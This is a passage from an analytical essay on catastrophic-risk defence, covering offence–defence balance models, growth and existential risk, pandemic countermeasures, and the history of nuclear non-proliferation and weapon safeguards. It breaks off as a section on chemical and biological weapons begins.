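Some defences are hard to decentralize. A household can clean its own air but cannot run a vaccine trial or find out what is spreading in another country.

### Is attack always cheaper?

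In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer rejects defensive technology as a safeguard for two reasons. People may not foresee every threat, and destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. He illustrates the second reason with a Cold War example. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States would respond by building more missiles. Building missiles cost less than building a system that could destroy them. According to Huemer, the Soviets then gave up the idea.

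McNamara did make this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, but Kosygin rejected it. In 1972 the two countries agreed by treaty to keep their missile defences very small. The Soviet Union still completed a system around Moscow, and Russia operates its successor today. But both sides gave up trying to protect their whole territory, which fits Huemer's point about cost, even if the story is oversimplified.

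The example is less helpful for the problem he is writing about, because McNamara was comparing two superpowers with large budgets. A society can vastly outspend private attackers. If an attack costs $100,000 and the defence against it costs $100 billion, the defence costs a million times as much but still takes less than 0.1 per cent of a year's world output. If the same defence stops every attack of that kind, a thousand attackers cost no more to stop than one. The cost ratio is decisive only when each new attack forces the defender to spend more.

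Attack is not always easier than defence. Adding one binary digit to an encryption key doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try, but requires almost no extra computation from the user. When another reader suggested defensive technology, Huemer repeated that defence is inherently at a disadvantage, but he gave no evidence beyond the example of missiles.

### How the balance changes with spending

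The *offence–defence balance* describes how hard an attack is to carry out compared with how hard it is to defend against. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance for a given technology can change when both sides spend more, even if the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

One of their models concerns software. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If both sides spend the same effort, x, then

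**usable flaws = x × (10 − x) ÷ 10**

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond five units of searching, it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows.

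Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions by land. A defending army with too few soldiers has to leave gaps in its line, and the invader can concentrate on one of them. With enough soldiers there are no gaps. Similarly, a wall along a whole border protects a country much more than twice as well as a wall along half of it. In 1940, for example, the German army invaded France by going around the fortifications of the Maginot Line.

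Missile defence probably does not follow the pattern. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the defender wants to let no more than one missile through on average. Under the simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the defender needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100, and 3,000 against 1,000. The number of interceptors needed per missile rises as the attack grows, which supports McNamara. A solid wall of interceptors would reverse this, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a wall of defensive drones is more plausible, because drones can hover and coordinate their movements.

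Spending eventually favours the defender only if full protection at any one point stops an attack there and the defender can protect every point. Software meets these conditions only approximately, because many users never install security fixes and programmers keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools for finding flaws to help attackers first and defenders later, though defenders might gain sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

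They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest which defences might work. If every possible pathogen is a point to defend and needs its own vaccine, no government could cover them all. But pathogens spread between people by only a few routes, namely air, water, food, touch, body fluids and insects. Blocking a route works against both known and unknown pathogens, so if the routes are the points to defend, covering them all is at least conceivable.

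### Would a richer world be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. They base this on the idea that richer societies can better afford expensive defences.

They first assume that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If the risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, as in Sotos's formula, so faster progress cannot make it more likely. If the risk does fall towards zero, faster progress shortens the dangerous stages. A civilization that spends 100 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them, or about 95 per cent if it passes through the same stages in 50 years. Stopping progress altogether would hold the risk at its present level, so catastrophe would eventually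 be certain unless that level is zero.

This gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in what people choose to buy. In their main model,

**yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β**

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The number k is a constant. Because α is above zero, technology by itself makes the world more dangerous, but β is larger than α, so safety spending can more than offset the added danger. In the simulation, α = 1 and β = 2, so a doubling of technology doubles the risk if people keep consuming the same share. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the new wealth on safety, x halves and so does the risk.

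A poor society would rather have more food and better houses than a slightly lower chance of extinction. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore spend a growing share of their resources on safety, and the risk first rises and then falls. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found one in pollution. The risk falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of a further dollar by more than half.

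Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the current risk at 0.1 per cent a year in their simulation, and the risk starts to fall around 2050. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 of a percentage point. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

Huemer would object to the requirement that β be larger than α, which means that protection can keep up with danger if people spend enough on it. If that is false, even Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model makes catastrophe unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The model therefore cannot refute the claim that attack has a lasting advantage, because the opposite is one of its assumptions.

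It also assumes that progress speeds up evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed timetable while only the dangerous technology accelerates. The total risk then goes from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Their result is therefore compatible with differential development and does not support speeding up one dangerous field.

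Some risks come from inventing a technology, not from living with it. If each experiment in a series has a fixed chance of destroying the world, running them sooner does not change the total risk, but abandoning them would reduce it. According to a passage that 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) appears to quote from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper (2025), faster growth increases this kind of risk if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger. The safest rate of growth is then finite, but still above zero as long as the existing technology carries any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the revised paper's abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high".

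Finally, a single planner sets safety spending in the model by weighing costs and benefits for everyone, whereas real governments compete. A commenter on an early draft, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), pointed out that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend money on dangerous weapons however rich they are. Because the planner can set the world's level of risk, lone attackers are also, in effect, already stopped in the model. The model supports the modest claim that rich societies can afford more protection and will probably want it, but whether they get it depends on who makes the decisions.

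### Pandemics as the test

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and government researchers had settled the design of a vaccine, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time after that. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. Half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a vaccine by about November 2021, nearly 22 months after publication. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in twenty had received a dose by then.

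The two-day vaccine design depended on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses. Scientists have known the genome of HIV since 1985 and still have no vaccine against it. An attacker might also aim to defeat vaccines. Nielsen mentions mousepox, which researchers accidentally made far more lethal, and later made lethal even to vaccinated mice.

A simple calculation shows how much time a vaccine needs. Suppose doctors notice a new disease when 1,000 people have it, and the goal is to keep the total below 80 million, or 1 per cent of humanity, until the vaccine is ready. The number of cases can double about 16 times in between. If the wait is T days, then

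**slowest doubling time needed ≈ T ÷ 16**

| Wait for the vaccine | Cases must double no faster than every |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 6 days |
| 326 days (Britain's authorization of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine) | 20 days |
| 660 days (half the world with a first dose) | 40 days |

Before restrictions began, Covid-19 cases in many cities doubled about every three days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to have a vaccine within 100 days in future pandemics. Even if it succeeds, something else has to slow the disease to half the early speed of Covid-19 or less until the vaccine is ready.

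Early detection gains little time when an outbreak spreads quickly. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a city's sewage and look for anything that is spreading, which in principle can reveal a germ nobody has seen before. Detecting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 1,000 would gain about 3.3 doublings. That is ten days if cases double every three days, but 66 days if they double every 20, so early detection is worth much more in a society that can already slow an outbreak down.

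Sequencing matters most for a disease that spreads without obvious symptoms. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, distinguishes "wildfire" pandemics, which spread too quickly for a vaccine to arrive in time, from "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people before anyone falls ill, as HIV did. Sequencing could expose a stealth pandemic years early. Everyone would soon know about a wildfire pandemic, but they would need protection that had been stockpiled in advance.

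### Masks and ultraviolet light

A good mask works even when no one has identified the germ. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-mask respirator cuts the contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. Reusable ones last for months. At $50 each, a billion of them for the workers who keep food, water, power and hospitals going would cost $50 billion, or about 0.04 per cent of a year's world output. They would have to be stockpiled in advance, because factories could not make them in time. In March 2020 American officials said that the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks that medical workers would need in a full-scale pandemic.

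Germicidal far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, would protect people without requiring them to do anything. The light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, damages germs in the air but hardly penetrates the dead outer layer of human skin or the film of tears on the eye, so lamps can run while people are in the room. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) reports that five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent in a test room where bacteria were released continuously. This was equivalent to replacing the air another 184 times an hour. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus in an occupied room* (Buonanno et al., 2024) reports that lamps reduced the amount of infectious mouse virus in the air by 99.8 per cent in a room where staff clean mouse cages.

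Both experiments measured germs in the air, not how many people fell ill, and the evidence on illness is weaker. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older kind of ultraviolet light in the shared areas of Australian care homes. They found about a tenth fewer respiratory infections, too small a difference to rule out chance. Residents could still infect each other in places without lamps. Far-UVC also produces a little ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals indoors, so the rooms still need fresh air.

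The care homes illustrate a general problem. An outbreak shrinks only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number is R without any protection, then

**share of infections to prevent > 1 − 1/R**

To stop a disease from spreading, measures must prevent more than two-thirds of infections if its R is 3, and more than 90 per cent if its R is 10. If masks prevent 70 per cent of infections and lamps prevent 70 per cent of the rest, only 9 per cent remain, which is just enough to stop a disease with an R of 10. But if 30 per cent of infections happen at home, where people wear no masks and have no lamps, even perfect protection everywhere else would leave that disease with an R of 3.

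Defence can beat an engineered outbreak only if protection that works against any germ is in place before the release, in homes as well as workplaces. Essential workers must trust it enough to keep going to work. If it cannot bring R below one, it must slow the disease until an effective vaccine arrives. An attacker who knows that a city has clean air could choose a germ that spreads by touch or by insects, though such germs usually spread more slowly. All of this protection is possible with present engineering, and the first steps cost little compared with Covid-19, but no country has put the whole combination in place.

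### Who would pay for it

Part of the reason is that the people who pay for defences get only a small share of the benefit. Suppose lamps for a restaurant cost $1,000 a year. They save the owner $300 in sick leave and save $3,000 in illness among customers and the people those customers would have infected. The total benefit is $3,300, but the owner loses $700 by buying the lamps. A *public good*, in economics, is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods. Huemer agrees that protection against the end of the world is a public good, since anyone who provides it greatly benefits people who have paid nothing.

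Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make it profitable to develop protective technologies first. Buterin at least recognizes the problem and has helped to develop new ways of funding public goods. The problem is also smaller for defences with everyday uses. Clean air prevents colds and influenza every winter, so schools and employers have some reason to pay for it now. A warehouse full of respirators earns nothing until the disaster comes, and even then governments may stop the owner from charging a high price.

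One of Huemer's readers expected the government's response to an engineered virus to be inept, and thought the free market might find a vaccine sooner. In 2020 companies developed and made the most successful vaccines in the West, but governments took on much of the financial risk. In July the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, provided regulators authorized it. Another reader warned that governments fail too, and the empty mask stockpile supports his point that the state won't necessarily supply a public good well.

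Technical prevention therefore still needs institutions, but less intrusive ones than Bostrom's. Governments need taxes and competent officials to buy masks, set standards for indoor air and promise to pay for vaccines, but they do not need to monitor what people do in private.

### Does defence have to be complete?

In their 2025 paper on AI governance, discussed in the previous section, Barnett and Scher judge that defence is unlikely to be good enough in every domain once powerful AI is widely available. Such AI might help people carry out biological, cyber or drone attacks, or attacks of a kind nobody has thought of, and a gap in the defences against any one of these might be enough to allow a catastrophe.

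A partial defence can still be worthwhile if it lowers the risk. The size of the reduction depends on whether attackers can switch methods. Suppose there are four methods, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and defences eliminate three of them. If attackers stick to the method they know, the yearly risk falls from about 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If they all move to the fourth method and are equally good at it, the risk stays at about 4 per cent. Real attackers would probably fall somewhere in between, since a virologist cannot easily become an expert on power grids.

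The reply fails against a dominant recipe for ruin that anybody could follow, because somebody would be sure to use it even if every other route were closed. The reply is much stronger for accidents. A careless laboratory worker does not look for the weakest defence, so every outbreak that clean air or a vaccine stopped would mean one fewer in total.

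## What nuclear weapons show

Nobody has built a missile defence that would stop a large nuclear attack. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and as far as anyone knows no private person has ever owned one. These last two facts need separate explanations, because whatever keeps terrorists from getting a bomb does not restrain a president who already commands thousands.

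### The material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so separating the two takes a large and precise industrial plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it, and workers behind heavy shielding then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to make these materials. About 4 per cent went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

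The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants worldwide, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world had 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for well over 100,000 bombs.

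So the material is scarce only in the sense that few organizations can make it and few hold it. It still needs guarding, mostly by national governments rather than the IAEA. By IPFM's figures, only about 173 of the 1,810 tonnes are under any international safeguards or monitoring. Governments guard the rest without outside checks, and most of it is in or for their weapons programmes.

Their guards have sometimes failed. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. Thieves have also stolen some material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports that most seizures of potential weapons material involved grams, and that the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. That December,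 police in Prague found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car, about a tenth of what a first bomb would need. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA still considers confirmed trafficking rare and mostly opportunistic, but nobody knows how many sales have gone undetected.

Bookkeeping has limits too. A plant that extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent cannot rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. The number of places to guard may soon grow. IPFM reports that in May 2025 the United States stopped its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and made the material available to industry.

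### Knowing a design and having the material

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb from public sources. A third joined them a year later. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily another country could do the same. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the supervisors communicated with the team only in writing so that their facial expressions could not reveal secrets.

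The physicists could have finished a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type much sooner, but they chose a plutonium design, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. A Livermore weapons designer, James Frank, then told them their bomb would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

People often cite the Nth Country Experiment as proof that anyone can design a nuclear weapon. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks this goes beyond the evidence. Censors removed most of the report, including its conclusions, but left a passage in which two reviewers wrote that Livermore's calculations disagreed with the team's. The reviewers also thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced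 a few kilotons at most. He points out that American and Soviet designers learned to trust their designs by testing thousands of weapons.

That uncertainty would matter more to a government, which needs its bomb to work, than to a terrorist, for whom even a fraction of a kiloton might be enough. The experiment therefore gives little reason to rely on keeping designs secret. It does show that the material is much harder to produce than the design, because the three people who attempted the design could not have made the plutonium. An appendix on costs assumed a reactor and processing plants worth $60 million (well over half a billion dollars in today's money), several hundred employees and 100 tons of uranium.

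Skill was a smaller but real barrier. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. He also doubted that stolen blueprints would be enough. Casting explosives and machining parts depend on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write down.

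### Agreements between governments

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from the uranium mine to the reactor. The proposal became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it at the United Nations. It drew on a report by American officials and scientists who thought that inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough, because a government could switch a peaceful plant to making weapons whenever it chose. If the authority alone could own such plants, finding one owned by anyone else would prove a violation.

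The Baruch Plan failed because neither side would go first. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own, wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

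The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a more modest bargain. It recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries agreed on common rules for nuclear sales.

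In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. There are now nine: the five recognized powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a forecast, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that never wanted a bomb gave up little by signing it. Iraq signed but ran a secret weapons programme, which went undiscovered until after its defeat in 1991 because inspectors had been visiting only the sites it declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since sought wider powers, but member states can refuse them.

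Some countries had the means to build nuclear weapons and held back. IPFM lists 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium belonging to Japan, enough for more than 5,000 bombs, although most of it is in Britain and France. Scarcity cannot explain why Japan has no bomb. Its own politics and the American promise to defend it are better explanations. Similar promises gave West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan less reason to build weapons, and when South Korea and Taiwan started programmes anyway, American pressure stopped them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Security guarantees keep the number of nuclear states down, but they do so by committing an existing nuclear state to risk nuclear war for its allies.

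Inspection works best as support for a country's decision to do without nuclear weapons, which is easier if it can see that its neighbours have none. The effort is small for the number of facilities covered. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field last year at more than 1,400 facilities, or about ten days at each.

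### Where the system failed

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm connected with a European uranium-enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and they also supplied Libya with a bomb design. Export controls failed because the network bought parts from many companies in several countries, and some of those companies did not know what the parts were for. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's army and government knew.

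A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than the giant factories of the 1940s, so Khan's business weakened the chokepoint, but it did not remove it. His customers were all governments, and even Libya, which had oil money, foreign designs and thousands of parts, never enriched a useful quantity of uranium.

North Korea used another gap. It joined the treaty in 1985, acquired the ability to make plutonium, and clashed with inspectors who suspected it had made more than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the treaty allows at three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem years earlier, and other governments tried sanctions, aid and negotiation, but none was willing to fight a war over it.

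Iran is the opposite case, because governments did use force. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, and the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs, though Iran would probably enrich it further first. Israel and the United States bombed the sites that month and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November the IAEA still could not verify where the uranium was or what state it was in.

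According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr power plant, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The bombing may have set back Iran's ability to build a weapon, but it also led to the loss of the inspections that tracked its nuclear material. Iran could still follow North Korea out of the treaty, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament has discussed doing so.

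The treaty's members are also finding it harder to agree. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a joint statement. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) quotes the conference chairman as saying that a clause on Iran was a very important reason. Negotiators had already cut concerns about North Korea's programme and a direct call for new American-Russian arms talks from the draft, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The chairman called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", as Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports. The treaty still remains in force, and its inspections do not depend on these conferences.

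New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year, to 9,745, and more than 2,000 warheads are ready for launch at short notice.

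### Locks on the weapons

In the 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American soldiers were supposed to keep control of them, but members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found a lone sentry with a rifle guarding aircraft with German pilots and American bombs. A rogue officer, coup plotters or a thief might have got past him. In 1962 Kennedy ordered that the weapons in Europe be fitted with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authority. Later versions are built into the weapon's inner workings and can disable it after too many wrong attempts.

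Coded locks can stop a thief from using a nuclear weapon, but some commanders resisted them because a late code or a faulty device might also block a lawful launch. The US Navy kept these locks off its missile submarines for decades. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delays. The Air Force has denied this.

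Britain relied on its officers for longer. In the 1960s the government's chief scientific adviser recommended coded locks, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The Navy also needed its submarines to be able to retaliate if a Soviet attack destroyed London and killed everyone who knew the codes. A submarine's captain therefore needed his crew's cooperation to launch, but no code from outside. Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a cylindrical key, much like one for a bicycle lock, until Britain retired the last of those bombs in 1998.

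As far as the public knows, nobody has ever stolen a complete nuclear weapon, so no thief has tested the locks on one. But accidents have tested other safety devices. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Designers later built much stronger protection against accidents. But no lock or switch can stop a launch that a head of government has properly ordered, because designers have to make sure such an order works.

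### Officers who held back

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine *B-59* to the surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff.

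American naval records confirm the chase, the charges and the surfacing, but not what the officers said to each other. The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov voted no, goes beyond what Orlov reported. Another Soviet captain from the same mission doubted that Savitsky gave the order. When Arkhipov described the incident at a conference in 1997, he said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and opened fire nearby. Historians disagree about whether the captains had authority to use the torpedo without orders from Moscow. Arkhipov probably helped to calm a frightened captain, but nobody can show that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

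The evidence about Stanislav Petrov is better. On 26 September 1983 he was in charge at a Soviet command centre when satellites signalled the launch of five American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that radar showed nothing, and that he did not trust the new system. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds. A retired Soviet general who had commanded the missile-defence forces confirmed the outline of the story in the 1990s.

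Historians dispute how close the incident came to causing war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Still, US-Soviet relations were at their worst in years, and a report that the missiles were real would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide.

These cases partly support the view that individual restraint matters. Petrov correctly judged that no attack was happening, and did not have to decide whether to retaliate against a real one. More importantly, both men were averting dangers that governments had created. A navy gave Savitsky his torpedo, and Petrov's false alarm threatened the world only because two governments kept thousands of missiles ready to fire. No one could have counted on such men being on duty, either. If nine in ten officers would have done the same, the chance of ten such incidents all ending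 well would be only about 35 per cent.

### Good design or luck

The reasons individuals have no nuclear weapons are fairly clear. The material is hard to make, and the governments that have it mostly guard it well. The difficulty of making it would not matter if the existing 1,800 tonnes of plutonium and uranium were unguarded, and guarding would not work if weapons could be made from common materials, like the glass and batteries in "easy nukes". The treaty helps indirectly, because fewer nuclear programmes mean fewer stores to steal from. Secrecy about design probably adds some delay. Individual restraint has played little part, since almost nobody outside a government has ever had the choice.

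Why governments have not used the weapons again is much harder to establish. Fear of retaliation, a custom of non-use, careful officers, safety devices and luck could each account for part of it, and there is only one history to study. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without Petrov or with better locks. The length of the peace says less than one might expect about how safe it was:

| Assumed yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 |
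|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year. But someone who initially thought 0.1 and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one, which still leaves a tenfold range for the risk in any future year.

Survivors' evidence is also biased. Imagine 1,000 worlds like this one, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that kills everybody. After 81 years, about 443 would still have people in them, and historians in all of them would find no record of such a war. They would also find none if the risk had been 0.1 per cent. Philosophers disagree about how much people should correct for this when estimating a risk. The problem is less severe for nuclear war than for a germ that kills everyone, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it.

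Near misses are more informative, because people survive to study them and because they show which safeguards failed. But governments keep many of them secret, and those that become public can be interpreted in more than one way. At Goldsboro, the safety system seems to have been dangerously weak, since so little of it was left, although one can also say that it worked, since the bomb did not explode. Engineers install several barriers so that the failure of one will not matter, so when nearly all of them fail, the system is weak even if the last one holds.

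Bostrom attributes humanity's escape to luck, but two kinds of luck are involved. First, physics made the material hard to produce, and it will stay hard unless somebody invents a much easier method. Second, particular alarms and accidents ended well, and every future one has to end well too. The people who guard plutonium depend mainly on the difficulty of producing it, while everyone within range of a missile also depends on alarms and accidents continuing to end well.

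### Without a scarce material

No institution in this history has had to control a weapon that people could make from ordinary supplies. IAEA inspectors measure kilograms of nuclear material and visit large facilities. Someone can copy a computer file or genetic sequence without removing the original, so inspectors could find everything in place even after a theft. Governments would also have less time to respond than they had with North Korea, which tested its first bomb 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

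Some of the methods could still carry over if regulators found something else scarce, such as an unusual machine, a specialized supplier or a rare skill. Khan's network shows how technology can leak when it has many suppliers in different countries. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that the need for practical skill can slow people down even after a design is public, at least until machines can do the skilled work. The Baruch Plan's central idea might be easier to apply to a new technology than to the bomb, because a few supervised organizations could run the dangerous equipment before anybody had an arsenal to give up. Coded locks, like other built-in safeguards, would help only where buyers cannot build their own machines.

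Of the three safeguards, individual restraint carries over least from nuclear weapons to other technologies. Arkhipov and Petrov were experienced officers chosen by their services, and a nuclear war would have required decisions by other people too. If a technology needed no scarce material, no one would select its users, and each could act alone.

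## What chemical and biological weapons show

Chemical and biological weapons don't need a material as rare as plutonium. Industry makes many poisonous chemicals by the tonne, and dangerous germs occur in nature and multiply by themselves. Yet private attackers have killed few people with these weapons, far fewer than would be expected if scarce material were all that kept mass killing in the hands of governments.

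| Attack | People behind it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon salad bars, 1984 | A few followers of the guru Rajneesh | None (751 people fell ill) |
| American anthrax letters, 2001 | One, according to the FBI | 5 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's germ attacks in Japan, 1990 and 1993 | About a dozen cult leaders, with helpers | None known |
| Aum Shinrikyo's main nerve-gas attacks, 1994 and 1995 | About a dozen cult leaders, with helpers | 21 |
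| Chemical attack on Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | The Iraqi government | 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Germ attacks in China, 1930s and 1940s | The Japanese army | Thousands at least; some estimates exceed 200,000 |

Each of the two government campaigns killed at least a hundred times as many people as the worst private one. Size did not help private attackers, though. If the FBI is right, one man killed more people with germs than did a cult with thousands of members and millions of dollars.

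Chemical weapons cannot plausibly devastate civilization on their own. Attackers would have to repeat even an attack as deadly as Halabja about 240,000 times to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Anthrax hardly spreads between people, so it has a similar limit. Bostrom is most concerned about a deadly germ that spreads widely from person to person, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever released one.

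### A cult with money and scientists

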